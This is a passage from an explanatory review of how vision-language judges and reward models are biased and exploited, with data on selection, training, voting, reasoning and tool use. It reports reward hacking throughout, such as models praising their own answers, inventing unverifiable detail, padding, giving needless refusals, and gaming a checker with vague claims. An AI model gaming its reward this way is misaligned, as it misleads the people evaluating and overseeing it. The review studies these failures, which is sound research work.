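| 16 | 34.9% | 24.9% | 9.2 |
| 64 | 75.3% | 65.3% | 9.3 |

The bonus matters more as N rises for two reasons. A larger set is more likely to include at least one answer with an unsupported detail (19% for two answers, 81% for sixteen). The best answers are also closer together, with an average gap between the top two of 3.3 points for two answers but only 0.6 for sixteen, so 2 extra points more often change which answer is selected. The effect would grow more slowly if quality had no upper limit, because the best answers would then be further apart.

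Such a judge can look useful, as the last column shows. With eight answers, the winner's average quality is 8.8, just below the 8.9 an unbiased judge would achieve. A benchmark that measured only this quality would show a large improvement, even though unsupported details had more than doubled.

Training can have a similar effect. In reinforcement learning, developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model close to its original behavior. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, a paper about reward models for text, give the standard formula for the ideal result:

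new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(score / β)

β is the strength of the penalty. If answers with and without an unsupported detail are otherwise equally good, a bonus b for the detail multiplies the odds that an answer contains it by exp(b/β). If 10% of answers contain one at first and the bonus is 0.2, the share rises to 45% with β = 0.1 and to 86% with β = 0.05.

Training gives the model more ways to exploit the judge than selection does, because training can make the model frequently write things it used to write rarely. Selection can only pick from answers the model already generates.

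### Selecting answers to exam questions

Li and colleagues tested answer selection alongside their benchmark *VL-RewardBench* in 2024. Two open models, Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, each wrote eight answers to every question in the exam-style benchmark MMMU-Pro. Six judges then chose among the answers. GPT-4o, the strongest judge, raised LLaVA-OneVision-7B's score from 35.7% to 52.5%.

Judges that were more accurate on *VL-RewardBench* brought larger gains. The linear correlation was 0.946 for answers by Qwen2-VL-7B and 0.914 for answers by LLaVA-OneVision-7B.

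Six judges are enough to suggest that the relationship is positive but not to measure its strength. The usual 95% confidence intervals run from about 0.58 to 0.99 for the first correlation and from 0.40 to 0.99 for the second. The second correlation adds little independent support, because it comes from the same judges and questions.

The two tests also share content. Some of the reasoning pairs in *VL-RewardBench* come from MMMU-Pro, so a judge that is good at these questions has an advantage in both. A strong judge may solve the question itself and choose the answer that matches its own. This would not help it select captions or other open-ended descriptions, where a detailed false answer can more easily mislead it. The experiment also doesn't cover training.

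An imperfect judge can improve accuracy on exam questions. Suppose a model is right 35.7% of the time and writes two independent answers to each question. Both are right in 12.7% of cases, and exactly one is right in 45.9%. If the judge picks the right one in 65% of those latter cases, overall accuracy is 12.7% + 0.65 × 45.9%, or 42.6%. If it picks the right one only 40% of the time, accuracy falls to 31.1%, which is below the 35.7% expected from choosing at random.

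Selection lowered scores in some of the tests in *VL-GenRM*. Three models each wrote 16 answers to questions from LLaVA-Wild, a benchmark of questions about varied images, and four kinds of reward model chose among them. The table shows the change in points compared with no selection.

| Reward model | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL2.5-4B | LLaVA-Next-8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative | +2.0 | −2.7 | −4.7 | −1.8 |
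| Generative, yes or no only | +2.0 | −3.0 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| VL-GenRM, first stage | +1.3 | +0.1 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
| VL-GenRM, final stage | +0.8 | +0.5 | +1.5 | +0.9 |

The yes-or-no judge was right on 64.5% or 67.9% of the pairs in *VL-RewardBench*, depending on the model it was built from. Yet using it to select answers made them worse for two of the three models that wrote them. Accuracy above 50% on a fixed set of pairs therefore doesn't guarantee that selection will help. The judge also has to distinguish between answers from the same model, and it may badly overrate the one it ranks first out of 16.

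The most accurate judge wasn't always the most useful. On answers by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, both simpler reward models did better than VL-GenRM. But most of these differences are small, and some may be due to chance.

### Training against a judge

*Vero* reports that a model exploited its judge while being trained for visual reasoning. In preliminary runs, the model began to praise its own answers. One response ended with a list of its supposed virtues, including "strict adherence to observable facts". The model also added details that nobody could reliably determine from a screenshot, apparently to seem thorough.

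The developers report that stricter instructions to the judge, including a penalty for such commentary, were enough to stop the exploitation. This explains why their judging prompt warns against padding. They describe several examples, which show that the behavior occurred but not how often. Stricter instructions will probably work better against self-praise, which a judge can detect from the text alone, than against invented detail.

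Reward hacking, or raising a score without doing the task better, doesn't always make answers longer. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a vision-language judge to look for it. The criteria include generic answers that ignore the image, needless refusals, and short stock phrases that look safe. A check on length alone would miss these.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists guessing from language while ignoring the image as a main pattern of reward hacking in models that handle images. The survey draws this warning from other work, and the warning covers rule-based rewards as well as judges.

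Rule-based rewards can also encourage padding, so longer answers after training are not by themselves evidence of a flaw specific to judges. *VLM-R1* (2025) trained a model to find objects in images, using a standard measure of detection accuracy as the reward. The prompt named every object category that was present and several that were not. The model learned to report every named category, including the absent ones, and its outputs grew much longer. A modified reward kept the outputs short.

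Wang and colleagues, who developed RationalRewards, provide measurements from the neighboring field of image generation. They trained three image generators with different rewards. MultiReward gives only a score, while Qwen3-VL-32B and RationalRewards write a critique before scoring. The table shows overall results on UniGenBench++, a text-to-image benchmark.

| Generator | Before training | MultiReward | Qwen3-VL-32B | RationalRewards |
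|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 60.97 | 60.12 | 66.53 | 70.34 |
| SD-3.5-Medium | 60.71 | 62.55 | 66.71 | 70.56 |
| Qwen-Image | 78.36 | 75.61 | 80.17 | 82.60 |

Training with MultiReward made two of the three generators worse. Style scores fell by about 9 to 12 points in all three. Wang and colleagues also publish training curves and sample images showing the reward rising while the images visibly deteriorate, but they didn't count how many images were affected.

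RationalRewards argues that a reward model is harder to exploit if it has to justify its score. The results are consistent with this, but the reward models also differ in ways other than whether they write a critique, including how they were trained. A written justification can also be false, as earlier sections showed. RationalRewards also lowered SD-3.5-Medium's score for rendering text from 15.23 to 10.05, whereas MultiReward raised it to 21.84.

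### When models label the data for the next judge

A judge's mistakes can pass to later models if developers use its verdicts as training data. Suppose a vision-language model often mentions bicycles when describing street scenes that have none, and a judge that makes the same mistake labels these answers as better than correct ones. A new judge trained on these labels rewards the next model for mentioning bicycles, and that model then writes the answers for another round of labeling.

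More data of the same kind won't fix this. If the labeling model mislabeled a random 20% of pairs, the new judge could still learn the right pattern because the other 80% would be correct. But if the labeling model makes the same mistake on every street scene, nothing in the data contradicts that mistake. *VL-GenRM* uses the object detector described earlier for this reason.

The developers tested what this outside check contributed, and the benefit appears to depend on the model. Using the detector to verify the training pairs raised accuracy on hallucination pairs from 70.1% to 78.2% for a judge built on Qwen-VL-7B, but lowered it from 77.2% to 76.6% for one built on InternVL-4B.

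Adding model-written text could also reduce accuracy. When the developers trained the Qwen-based judge on rationales that described the image, its accuracy on hallucination pairs dropped from 78.2% to 60.4%. With rationales that only criticized errors, accuracy was 78.5%. The developers attribute the drop to false visual claims that the judge learns from its training data. Counting the false statements in both kinds of rationale would test this explanation.

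A judge can improve on some tasks when trained on its own output. After two more rounds of training on its own rationales, the Qwen-based judge improved from 78.5% to 83.6% on hallucination pairs. It fell from 62.3% to 57.9% on reasoning pairs, a difference of only about 14 pairs. The correct labels were already known in these rounds, so the training could not reinforce all of the judge's mistakes.

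Li and colleagues describe much the same loop as an opportunity, because better models make better judges, which select better data for the next models. Whether the loop helps or harms depends largely on whether the judge can catch the model's errors, and it can't if both misread images in the same way.

### Removing one bias can expose another

Developers can try to remove a known bias from the score before they use it, but the model being trained may then exploit a different one. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), a text-only project, a model trained against a small judge wrote excessively long replies and repeated earlier parts of the conversation. Adding a reward based on length "introduced other hacks".

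Lamparth and colleagues measured this effect, which they call reward bias substitution, also in a language model. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with group relative policy optimization, using scores from a separate reward model and a penalty for length:

reward = reward model's score − λ × number of tokens / 100

They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and repeated the training four times at each value. The table shows how the averages changed as λ rose from 0 to 8.

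| Measure | No penalty | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, with free-form answers | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model became more confident and its accuracy on TriviaQA fell. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused the shift. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, and the model's tendency to give way to the user did not change significantly.

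The cause within the model is less certain. Lamparth and colleagues interpret the result as pressure that moved from length to confidence. A simpler explanation is that phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure" take up space, so a model drops them when it has to be brief. Both could be true, because reward models often penalize such phrases anyway. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that the accuracy of five text reward models fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer expressed uncertainty.

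Attempts to remove a bias can also overcorrect. On grade-school mathematics problems, Fein and colleagues compared an incorrect answer of about 184 words with two correct ones, a concise version of about 171 words and a verbose one of about 477. A reward model without length bias should choose the correct answer equally often in both versions. An older model favored the verbose version. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove this preference, penalized length and sometimes chose the shorter incorrect answer over the verbose correct one.

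The researchers then identified and removed the direction in each reward model's internal representations that separates verbose from concise answers. When the models chose among 64 answers to each math problem, the average strength of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

The same method failed on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Even on questions that the reward models could otherwise answer, they favored a user's wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time. The researchers couldn't reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right or causing other problems. They didn't train a language model on the corrected rewards, so their study doesn't test substitution during training.

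### Why a test set can miss the problem

Developers usually check a correction on a fixed set of answers, but the model writes different answers after training, and the correction may not fit those. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this check can miss a failure. They construct four cases with the same reward model, correction and test results, but different starting models. After training, one case is a clean success, one improves overall but acquires another bias, one replaces the old bias with a new one without improving, and one overcorrects. Developers could not tell these cases apart using any score on the fixed set, even if they knew the true quality of every answer.

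The researchers also retested a published correction for length. When answers to all prompts were pooled, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But selection compares answers to the same prompt, and there the correction often failed. On one benchmark, it left three of the five reward models with a stronger length preference than before, now for short answers. On mathematics problems, one model's accuracy after selection fell by 3.6 points.

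They recommend testing a correction by using the judge to select answers or in a short training run, with at least two different starting models, and measuring other biases besides the targeted one. None of the 30 published works on reducing bias that they surveyed reported enough to rule out that one bias had replaced another.

### Would the same thing happen with images?

The proof covers any single-number reward, including a score from a generative judge. The measured results come from text-only language models and reward models. A length penalty would produce more false descriptions of images only if three further conditions held.

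The judge would need another bias that the model could exploit within a shorter answer. This seems likely, since Zou and colleagues found that GPT-4o still strongly favored the more informative of two answers when they were almost equally long. The model would also have to add unsupported detail without adding many words. "A red 1967 Ford Mustang" is hardly longer than "a red car parked outside", but it makes several more claims that could be false.

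Finally, the judge would have to miss enough of these false claims for the model to gain by making them. Whether it does depends on the image and the judge. A judge that reliably recognized the car would penalize the wrong model or year, while one that couldn't make it out might reward the answer for being more specific.

Developers could test all this by training the same vision-language model against the same judge with and without a length penalty. Raters who didn't know which version wrote each answer would count its false statements about the image, in total and per hundred words. If the penalty shortened answers but raised the total, substitution would be a plausible cause. If only the rate rose, the model might have cut harmless words and kept the same mistakes.

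## Do more reasoning, more votes or tools make the judgment better grounded?

A judge may misjudge an answer because it never received the relevant visual detail, or because it received the detail but did not use it. Voting, longer reasoning and stricter instructions work from the judge's first view of the image, so they can help only if that view includes the detail. Tools can supply new evidence, for example by enlarging part of an image or retrieving another page of a document.

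Reasoning made most judges more reliable overall but often left them no better at noticing when the image was wrong. ARM-Thinker, the tool-using judge that Ding and colleagues built, beat its base model by 18.5 percentage points on a benchmark designed for tool use, and still beat it by 13.1 points with its tools switched off.

### Asking the judge several times

In 2024, Li and colleagues tested majority voting on *VL-RewardBench* with up to nine votes per pair. GPT-4o's macro average rose from 60.3% with one vote to 62.7% with seven. GPT-4o-mini's stayed about the same, and many open models got worse. Qwen2-VL-72B's average fell by 1.7 points and Molmo-72B's by 2.6 between one vote and five.

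Voting amplifies whatever a judge does most of the time on a given pair. If p is the probability that a single vote is right, and the votes are independent, the majority of five is right with probability:

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If a judge picks the better response with probability p on each of five independent votes, the majority is right with probability 0.94 when p = 0.8 but only 0.16 when p = 0.3. Voting therefore improves accuracy on pairs the judge usually gets right and reduces it on pairs the judge usually gets wrong.

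Suppose p, the chance that a single vote is correct, is 0.8 on 60% of the pairs and 0.3 on the remaining 40%. One vote gives an accuracy of 60%, and a majority of five votes raises it to 63%. If the proportions are swapped, going from one vote to five lowers accuracy from 50% to 47.5%. These numbers are invented, but the changes are about as large as those Li and colleagues measured.

Votes about an image are likely to share errors because they all start from the same visual information. If the vision encoder blurs the digits of a zip code, they are blurred for every vote. The researchers also used a low temperature, which makes a model's outputs less random, so the votes were probably even more alike.

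*VL-RewardBench* may understate how well voting works in ordinary use. Most of its pairs were included because four small models misjudged them by majority vote, so similar models will often have a p below 0.5. The gain for GPT-4o is also less certain than it looks, because the macro average gives a third of its weight to only 183 general pairs, and 13 more correct verdicts among them would raise the average by 2.4 points.

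Voting can also reduce position bias, provided that the order of the answers varies.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Many recent models have a reasoning mode that generates a long intermediate text before the final output. In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee and colleagues tested several judges with and without this mode. The table shows overall reliability, which averages all nine tests, and Bias-Deviation for the two tests that change only the image. Each cell gives the result without reasoning, then with it, and higher is better.

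| Judge | Overall reliability | Black image | Mismatched image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.815 → 0.858 | 0.539 → 0.680 | 0.973 → 0.959 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.747 → 0.816 | 0.445 → 0.556 | 0.862 → 0.905 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.706 → 0.757 | 0.278 → 0.291 | 0.818 → 0.809 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 0.670 → 0.747 | 0.113 → 0.391 | 0.585 → 0.634 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.678 → 0.713 | 0.237 → 0.293 | 0.648 → 0.476 |
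| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.738 → 0.655 | 0.336 → 0.177 | 0.622 → 0.529 |

Five of the six judges became more reliable overall. Lee and colleagues suggest that reasoning leads a judge to examine every part of the input more thoroughly. Results with a black image fit this explanation, since they improved for the same five judges. A judge doesn't need sharp vision to notice that an image is black, so the improvement probably comes from how it uses that observation.

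With a mismatched image, however, only two judges improved. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined very slightly, while Qwen3-VL-30B declined a lot. Part of the overall gain also has little to do with checking an answer against an image. For Claude Opus 4.5, the second-largest improvement came from ignoring an irrelevant image attached to a text-only question.

Qwen3-VL-8B is the exception, as its reasoning version did worse. About two-thirds of the decline comes from the test that removes both the question and the image, where Bias-Deviation fell from 0.913 to 0.412. This test is a poor guide, because the reasoning version usually abstained when it could. But it also did worse with a black or mismatched image. The two versions were also released separately, so differences in training may contribute to the decline.

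### Telling the judge to inspect each input

Lee and colleagues also tried two changes to the prompt. One told the judge to verify the question, the image and the response. The other was more structured and required the judge to break the task into criteria, inspect each input in turn and then combine its findings.

Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking benefited most. Its overall reliability rose from 0.660 to 0.694 with the simple prompt and to 0.726 with the structured one. GPT-5 mini rose from 0.612 to about 0.645 with either prompt. LLaVA-Critic-7B fell from 0.647 to 0.600 with the simple prompt and reached only 0.653 with the structured one.

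Some of this improvement may come from having more guidance of any kind. A prompt that only explained the ten-point scale raised Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking to 0.674, about a fifth of the way to its best result. That best result is still slightly below the 0.738 that the version without reasoning scored with the ordinary prompt.

Such prompts can help a judge that has read the image correctly but anchors on the answer. They can't restore a detail that the encoder lost, and a judge told to inspect the image may write that it has done so without doing it. BIRCH gives the judge a more specific task, which is to correct both answers before comparing them, but GPT-4o still strongly preferred more detailed answers.

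### Are longer rationales better?

Most of the evidence on the length and structure of rationales comes from text-only judges. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared Qwen3-4B with and without its thinking mode and found that thinking made its verdicts more consistent under several biases. In the verbosity bias test, average consistency rose from 73.9% to 83.5%. The paper attributes this to reasoning, which it says helps the judge disregard superficial features such as length and order. But consistent verdicts can still be wrong, and the judge was not given images, so these results don't show whether reasoning improves visual grounding.

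Zhang and colleagues found that the structure of a rationale matters as well as its length. They split rationales into units, each with a criterion, an assessment and a partial verdict, then built two kinds of long rationale from them. A broad rationale combines criteria from several independent attempts. A deep one starts with a solution to the problem, which is then used to reassess the answers on a few criteria.

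The researchers trained versions of an 8-billion-parameter judge on each kind, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts. The table shows percentage accuracy on preference questions, such as which reply is more helpful, and on questions with a correct answer.

| Training rationales | Preference | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.9 | 76.4 |
| Broad | 71.0 | 71.5 |
| Deep | 71.0 | 77.7 |
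| Broad for preference, deep for correctness | 72.6 | 78.7 |

Broad rationales lowered accuracy by 4.9 points on questions with a correct answer. Before reinforcement learning, deep rationales also lowered accuracy on preference questions, from 68.2% to 65.9%, but this drop later disappeared.

If the pattern carries over to images, a rationale that covers more criteria could worsen grounding, because a judge can assess tone, structure and completeness without looking at the image. A deep rationale seems more promising, but it depends on the judge's own solution, and so on how well the judge reads the image. Earlier experiments in which vision-language judges first wrote their own answers had mixed results.

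There is little direct evidence from vision-language judges. UnifiedReward-Think only tied with VL-MDR, which writes no rationale. The two models also differ in their training, so the tie doesn't isolate the effect of the rationale.

### Training a model to judge

LLaVA-Critic is a version of LLaVA-OneVision fine-tuned on examples of judging. On *VL-RewardBench*, Li and colleagues found that this training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 14.7 points in the pointwise format and 9.2 points in the pairwise one. They counted only the pairs for which they could extract scores from the pointwise judge.

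These gains are less impressive than they sound. The pointwise judge ended at 52.9%, so the base model must have started at about 38.2%. Random guessing would score 50%, which is 11.8 points above that starting point and also above the pairwise judge's final 47.4%. One of the four models used to select the benchmark's hardest pairs was closely related to the base model, so any training that made the judge less like that model would have moved its accuracy toward 50%.

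*MM-JudgeBias* shows that the trained judges still have trouble with images. LLaVA-Critic-7B had a Bias-Deviation of 0.238 with a black image and 0.452 with a mismatched one. The 72-billion-parameter version did worse on both, and its overall reliability was lower (0.628 versus 0.647). Lee and colleagues conclude that training on critiques does not fix most of these weaknesses and that the base model's abilities still matter.

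### A judge that can use tools

Voting, reasoning and judge training leave the input unchanged. ARM-Thinker, by contrast, can add to it in a cycle of three steps. The judge first writes a thought about what it needs to know. It then acts, either by calling a tool or by giving its verdict. If it calls a tool, the software runs the tool and adds the result, called the observation, to the judge's input. A full judgment is a sequence of these steps:

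(q₀, t₀, o₀), (q₁, t₁, o₁), …, (q_L, t_L, o_L)

Here q is a thought, t a tool call and o an observation. The judge bases each new thought on everything before it, including the observations. ARM-Thinker's input therefore grows to include material it didn't generate, unlike a single-pass judge's.

The judge has three types of tool:

- An image tool crops and enlarges a region.
- Two document tools retrieve pages, either by a search query or by page number.
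- Nineteen text tools check whether an answer meets a stated requirement, such as a word limit or a required keyword.

A crop can add evidence by restoring detail that was lost when the image was shrunk. For example, if a scanned page has a five-digit zip code 40 pixels wide, and the system shrinks the page to a quarter of its width before encoding it, the zip code is left with 10 pixels, or two per digit. A crop from the original file restores all 40, while a crop from the shrunken copy only enlarges the blur. The judge can still choose the wrong region or misread it, so a tool reduces the risk of error without removing it.

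The software keeps an index of the candidate answers and all images, including new crops, so the judge can refer back to them. The judge can make one tool call per turn and try again if a call fails.

### Paying the judge to use its tools

Ding and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model that misread the zip code in their opening example. They first fine-tuned it on about 40,000 ordinary judging examples from the LLaVA-Critic data and about 6,000 tool-related examples. Stronger models had written the reasoning and tool calls, and the researchers kept only sequences with the right format, a correct verdict and a successful tool call.

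They then used group relative policy optimization in two stages. The reward in the first stage is:

reward = R_format + R_try, if the judge calls at least one tool

reward = R_format, if it calls none

The first stage thus rewards the model for calling a tool at all, whatever its verdict. Enlarging an empty patch of sky earns the same reward as enlarging the object in question. Ding and colleagues chose this reward to make the model explore its tools, which it rarely used before training.

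The second stage adds rewards for accuracy:

| Verdict | Tool use | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | At least one call | R_format + R_try |
| Correct | No successful call | R_format + R_accuracy |
| Correct | At least one successful call | R_format + R_accuracy + R_success |

Ding and colleagues describe the last bonus as a reward for tool use that directly contributes to a correct verdict, but the formula requires only a correct verdict and a successful tool call. Suppose R_format and R_accuracy are each 1 and R_success is 0.5. On an easy pair that the judge would get right anyway, it receives 2 without a tool and 2.5 with a successful but unnecessary tool call.

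The researchers compared this reward with two alternatives. Rewarding only accuracy and format led to about 0.7 tool calls per judgment and a final accuracy of 77.5%. Adding a constant bonus for tool calls led to about 1.15 calls and 78.5%. Their reward gave the highest accuracy, with about 1.12 calls. They interpret the stable number of calls as a sign that the judge had learned when tools are useful, but the constant bonus led to almost the same number, and a steady rate doesn't show that the calls come at the right moments.

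### How much of the gain comes from the tools?

ARM-Thinker averaged 64.0% on three reward-model benchmarks, 16.2 points more than its base model. It gained 17.7 points on VL-RewardBench, 12.5 on the text-only RewardBench-2 and 18.5 on ARMBench-VL, which the same researchers designed for tool-using judges. Its average also rose by 9.6 points to 76.5% on four tests of answering questions about detailed images, but these measure visual perception with tools rather than judgment.

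Ding and colleagues ran both models with and without tool calls to separate the effect of the tools from that of the training. The table gives accuracy in percent. V* and HR-Bench are among the tests of detailed images, and HR-Bench comes in two resolutions.

| Model | ARMBench-VL | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no tools | 46.1 | 75.4 | 69.1 | 64.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, tools | 44.3 | 50.3 | 60.1 | 51.8 |
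| ARM-Thinker, no tools | 59.2 | 82.2 | 76.6 | 70.5 |
| ARM-Thinker, tools | 64.6 | 86.4 | 80.1 | 73.7 |

Without tools, ARM-Thinker scores 13.1 points higher than the base model on ARMBench-VL, although the paper calls the two comparable. Allowing tools adds another 5.4 points, so most of the gain comes from training. On the other three tests, training accounts for roughly two-thirds of the total gain.

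How the benefit is divided between tools and training depends on which is added first. Tools lowered the untrained model's accuracy on all four tests, including by 25 points on V*. They helped only after the model had learned to use them, so part of the benefit comes from combining tools with training.

The 13.1 points could come from better use of the first view of the image. They could also come from clues in the wording, since language models wrote the wrong answers for most of the training and test pairs. Different models wrote the wrong answers in the two sets, which makes shared clues less likely. Running the trained judge without images would help show which explanation is right.

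Across the three parts of ARMBench-VL, accuracy rose most on instruction following, where the tools check text, from 45.4% to 73.8%. It rose from 51.8% to 67.6% on fine visual detail and from 41.1% to only 52.4% on long documents, the setting of the zip code example. These questions appear to offer two possible verdicts each, so guessing would score about 50%. GPT-4o reached 58.7%.

The ablation doesn't separate the three parts, so some of the 5.4 points may come from counting words rather than from better visual perception. But the gains of 3 to 4 points on V* and HR-Bench show that image tools help the trained model perceive small details.

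*VR-Thinker* applies the same idea to video. Its reward model fetches visual evidence as it reasons, and the 7-billion-parameter version scored 82.3% on GenAI-Bench.

### Do tools make rationales more truthful?

ARM-Thinker's results concern verdicts and answers. The best evidence on whether rationales are true comes from Wang and colleagues' study of meme classifiers, which measured how many visual statements the image supports. They tested five methods for inspecting an image more closely. Visual CoT picks out one region and uses a crop of it to answer. DyFo and ZoomEye search the image by moving between wider and closer views. DeepEyes and Thyme use reinforcement learning to teach a model to crop or otherwise process the image.

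Their tables allow 56 comparisons between closer inspection and an ordinary single-pass rationale, across methods, base models and meme collections. The share of supported facts was higher with closer inspection in only six. Many of the declines were small, but they often accompanied better classification. On the misogyny collection, DeepEyes raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-32B's labels from 69.3% to 82.8%, while the share of supported facts fell from 80.6% to 74.1%.

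Wang and colleagues think the models use their tools too rarely and too crudely. With DyFo, Qwen2.5-VL-7B used a tool on 21% to 28% of memes. It made a focused crop on only 12% to 15%, even though any crop covering less than 85% of the image counted as focused.

Infrequent tool use can't be the whole explanation. Qwen3-VL-32B used tools most often, on 51% to 66% of memes, yet its share of supported facts fell by 1.2 to 4.7 points. Closer inspection may prompt a model to make more specific claims, which are easier to get wrong.

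The measurement may also be biased against tools, because the checking model never receives the crops. If a classifier zooms in and correctly reads a tiny label, the checking model may not be able to read that label and may mark the statement as unsupported. This may be rare with memes, which usually have large text and simple pictures, but it would matter more for scanned documents. Giving the checking model the same crops would reduce the problem.

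### Rewarding tools only when they improve the rationale

Wang and colleagues propose a training method that compares rationales written with and without tools. Before training, the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B writes a rationale for each example without tools, and the checking procedure calculates the share of facts that the image supports. This becomes a fixed reference score. During training, the model can use tools, and the procedure scores each new rationale in the same way:

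improvement = score of the new rationale − reference score

The model receives a bonus if the rationale's score exceeds the reference by more than a small tolerance, and an equal penalty if it falls below the reference by more than that tolerance. With a reference of 0.75 and a tolerance of 0.05, a rationale that scores 0.90 receives the bonus, one that scores 0.78 receives neither, and one that scores 0.60 receives the penalty. The total reward also includes terms for the correct label, the right format and the share of supported facts itself.

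ARM-Thinker's first stage would reward a tool call in all three cases. The new method is meant to reward a call only when it leads to a better-supported rationale. The table gives average percentages over the four meme collections for models built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Training | Correct labels | Supported facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7 | 76.7 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 70.4 | 75.4 |
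| Thyme | 74.2 | 76.5 |
| New method without the comparison | 72.3 | 86.7 |
| New method | 74.4 | 96.3 |

Unsupported facts fell from 23.3% to 3.7%, with no loss of accuracy compared with Thyme. Rewarding supported facts directly produced more than half of the improvement over standard reinforcement learning, and the comparison with the reference added another 9.6 points.

But the comparison doesn't isolate the contribution of the tools. The reference comes from the original model and never changes, so a model that learns to write more careful rationales can beat it without help from a tool. As written, the formula doesn't require a tool call. The bonus also puts more weight on the share of supported facts, and increasing the direct reward might have had a similar effect. A stricter method would compare the current model's rationales with and without tools on the same image.

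The model may also have learned to satisfy the checking procedure, because the same kind of score serves as both reward and test. The score is a proportion, so a model can raise it by making fewer and vaguer claims. The paper's own example suggests this. On the meme in which Thyme mistook a bottle of bleach for cough drops, the newly trained model zoomed in on the caption and correctly labeled the meme harmful. But its rationale mentions only "a political figure and a product". That is safer than naming the wrong product, but it doesn't identify the bleach, which is what makes the meme dangerous.

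The average score for whether the rationales correctly explain why a meme is harmful or harmless also rose, from 76.5 to 81.0, so the model was still explaining its judgments. A human count of true, false and missing details would show how much of the gain in supported facts comes from better vision and how much from caution.

The training takes a lot of compute. Wang and colleagues used eight H20 graphics processors with 96 gigabytes of memory each. The model makes eight attempts at each example, and other models must extract and check the facts in every attempt. With five facts per rationale, that would mean 40 image checks each time an example comes up, in addition to the reference run. After training, the checking models are no longer needed, but every tool call still adds another round of generation.

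A judge comparing answers would also need to check the relevant facts. In the harbor example, a judge could use a tool to describe a blue sail perfectly and still miscount the boats. Developers could test whether the verdict depends on the tool's output by secretly replacing a crop of the boats with a crop of the sky, or the correct document page with an unrelated one. If the judge reached the same verdict just as confidently, the tool's output probably had little effect on it.
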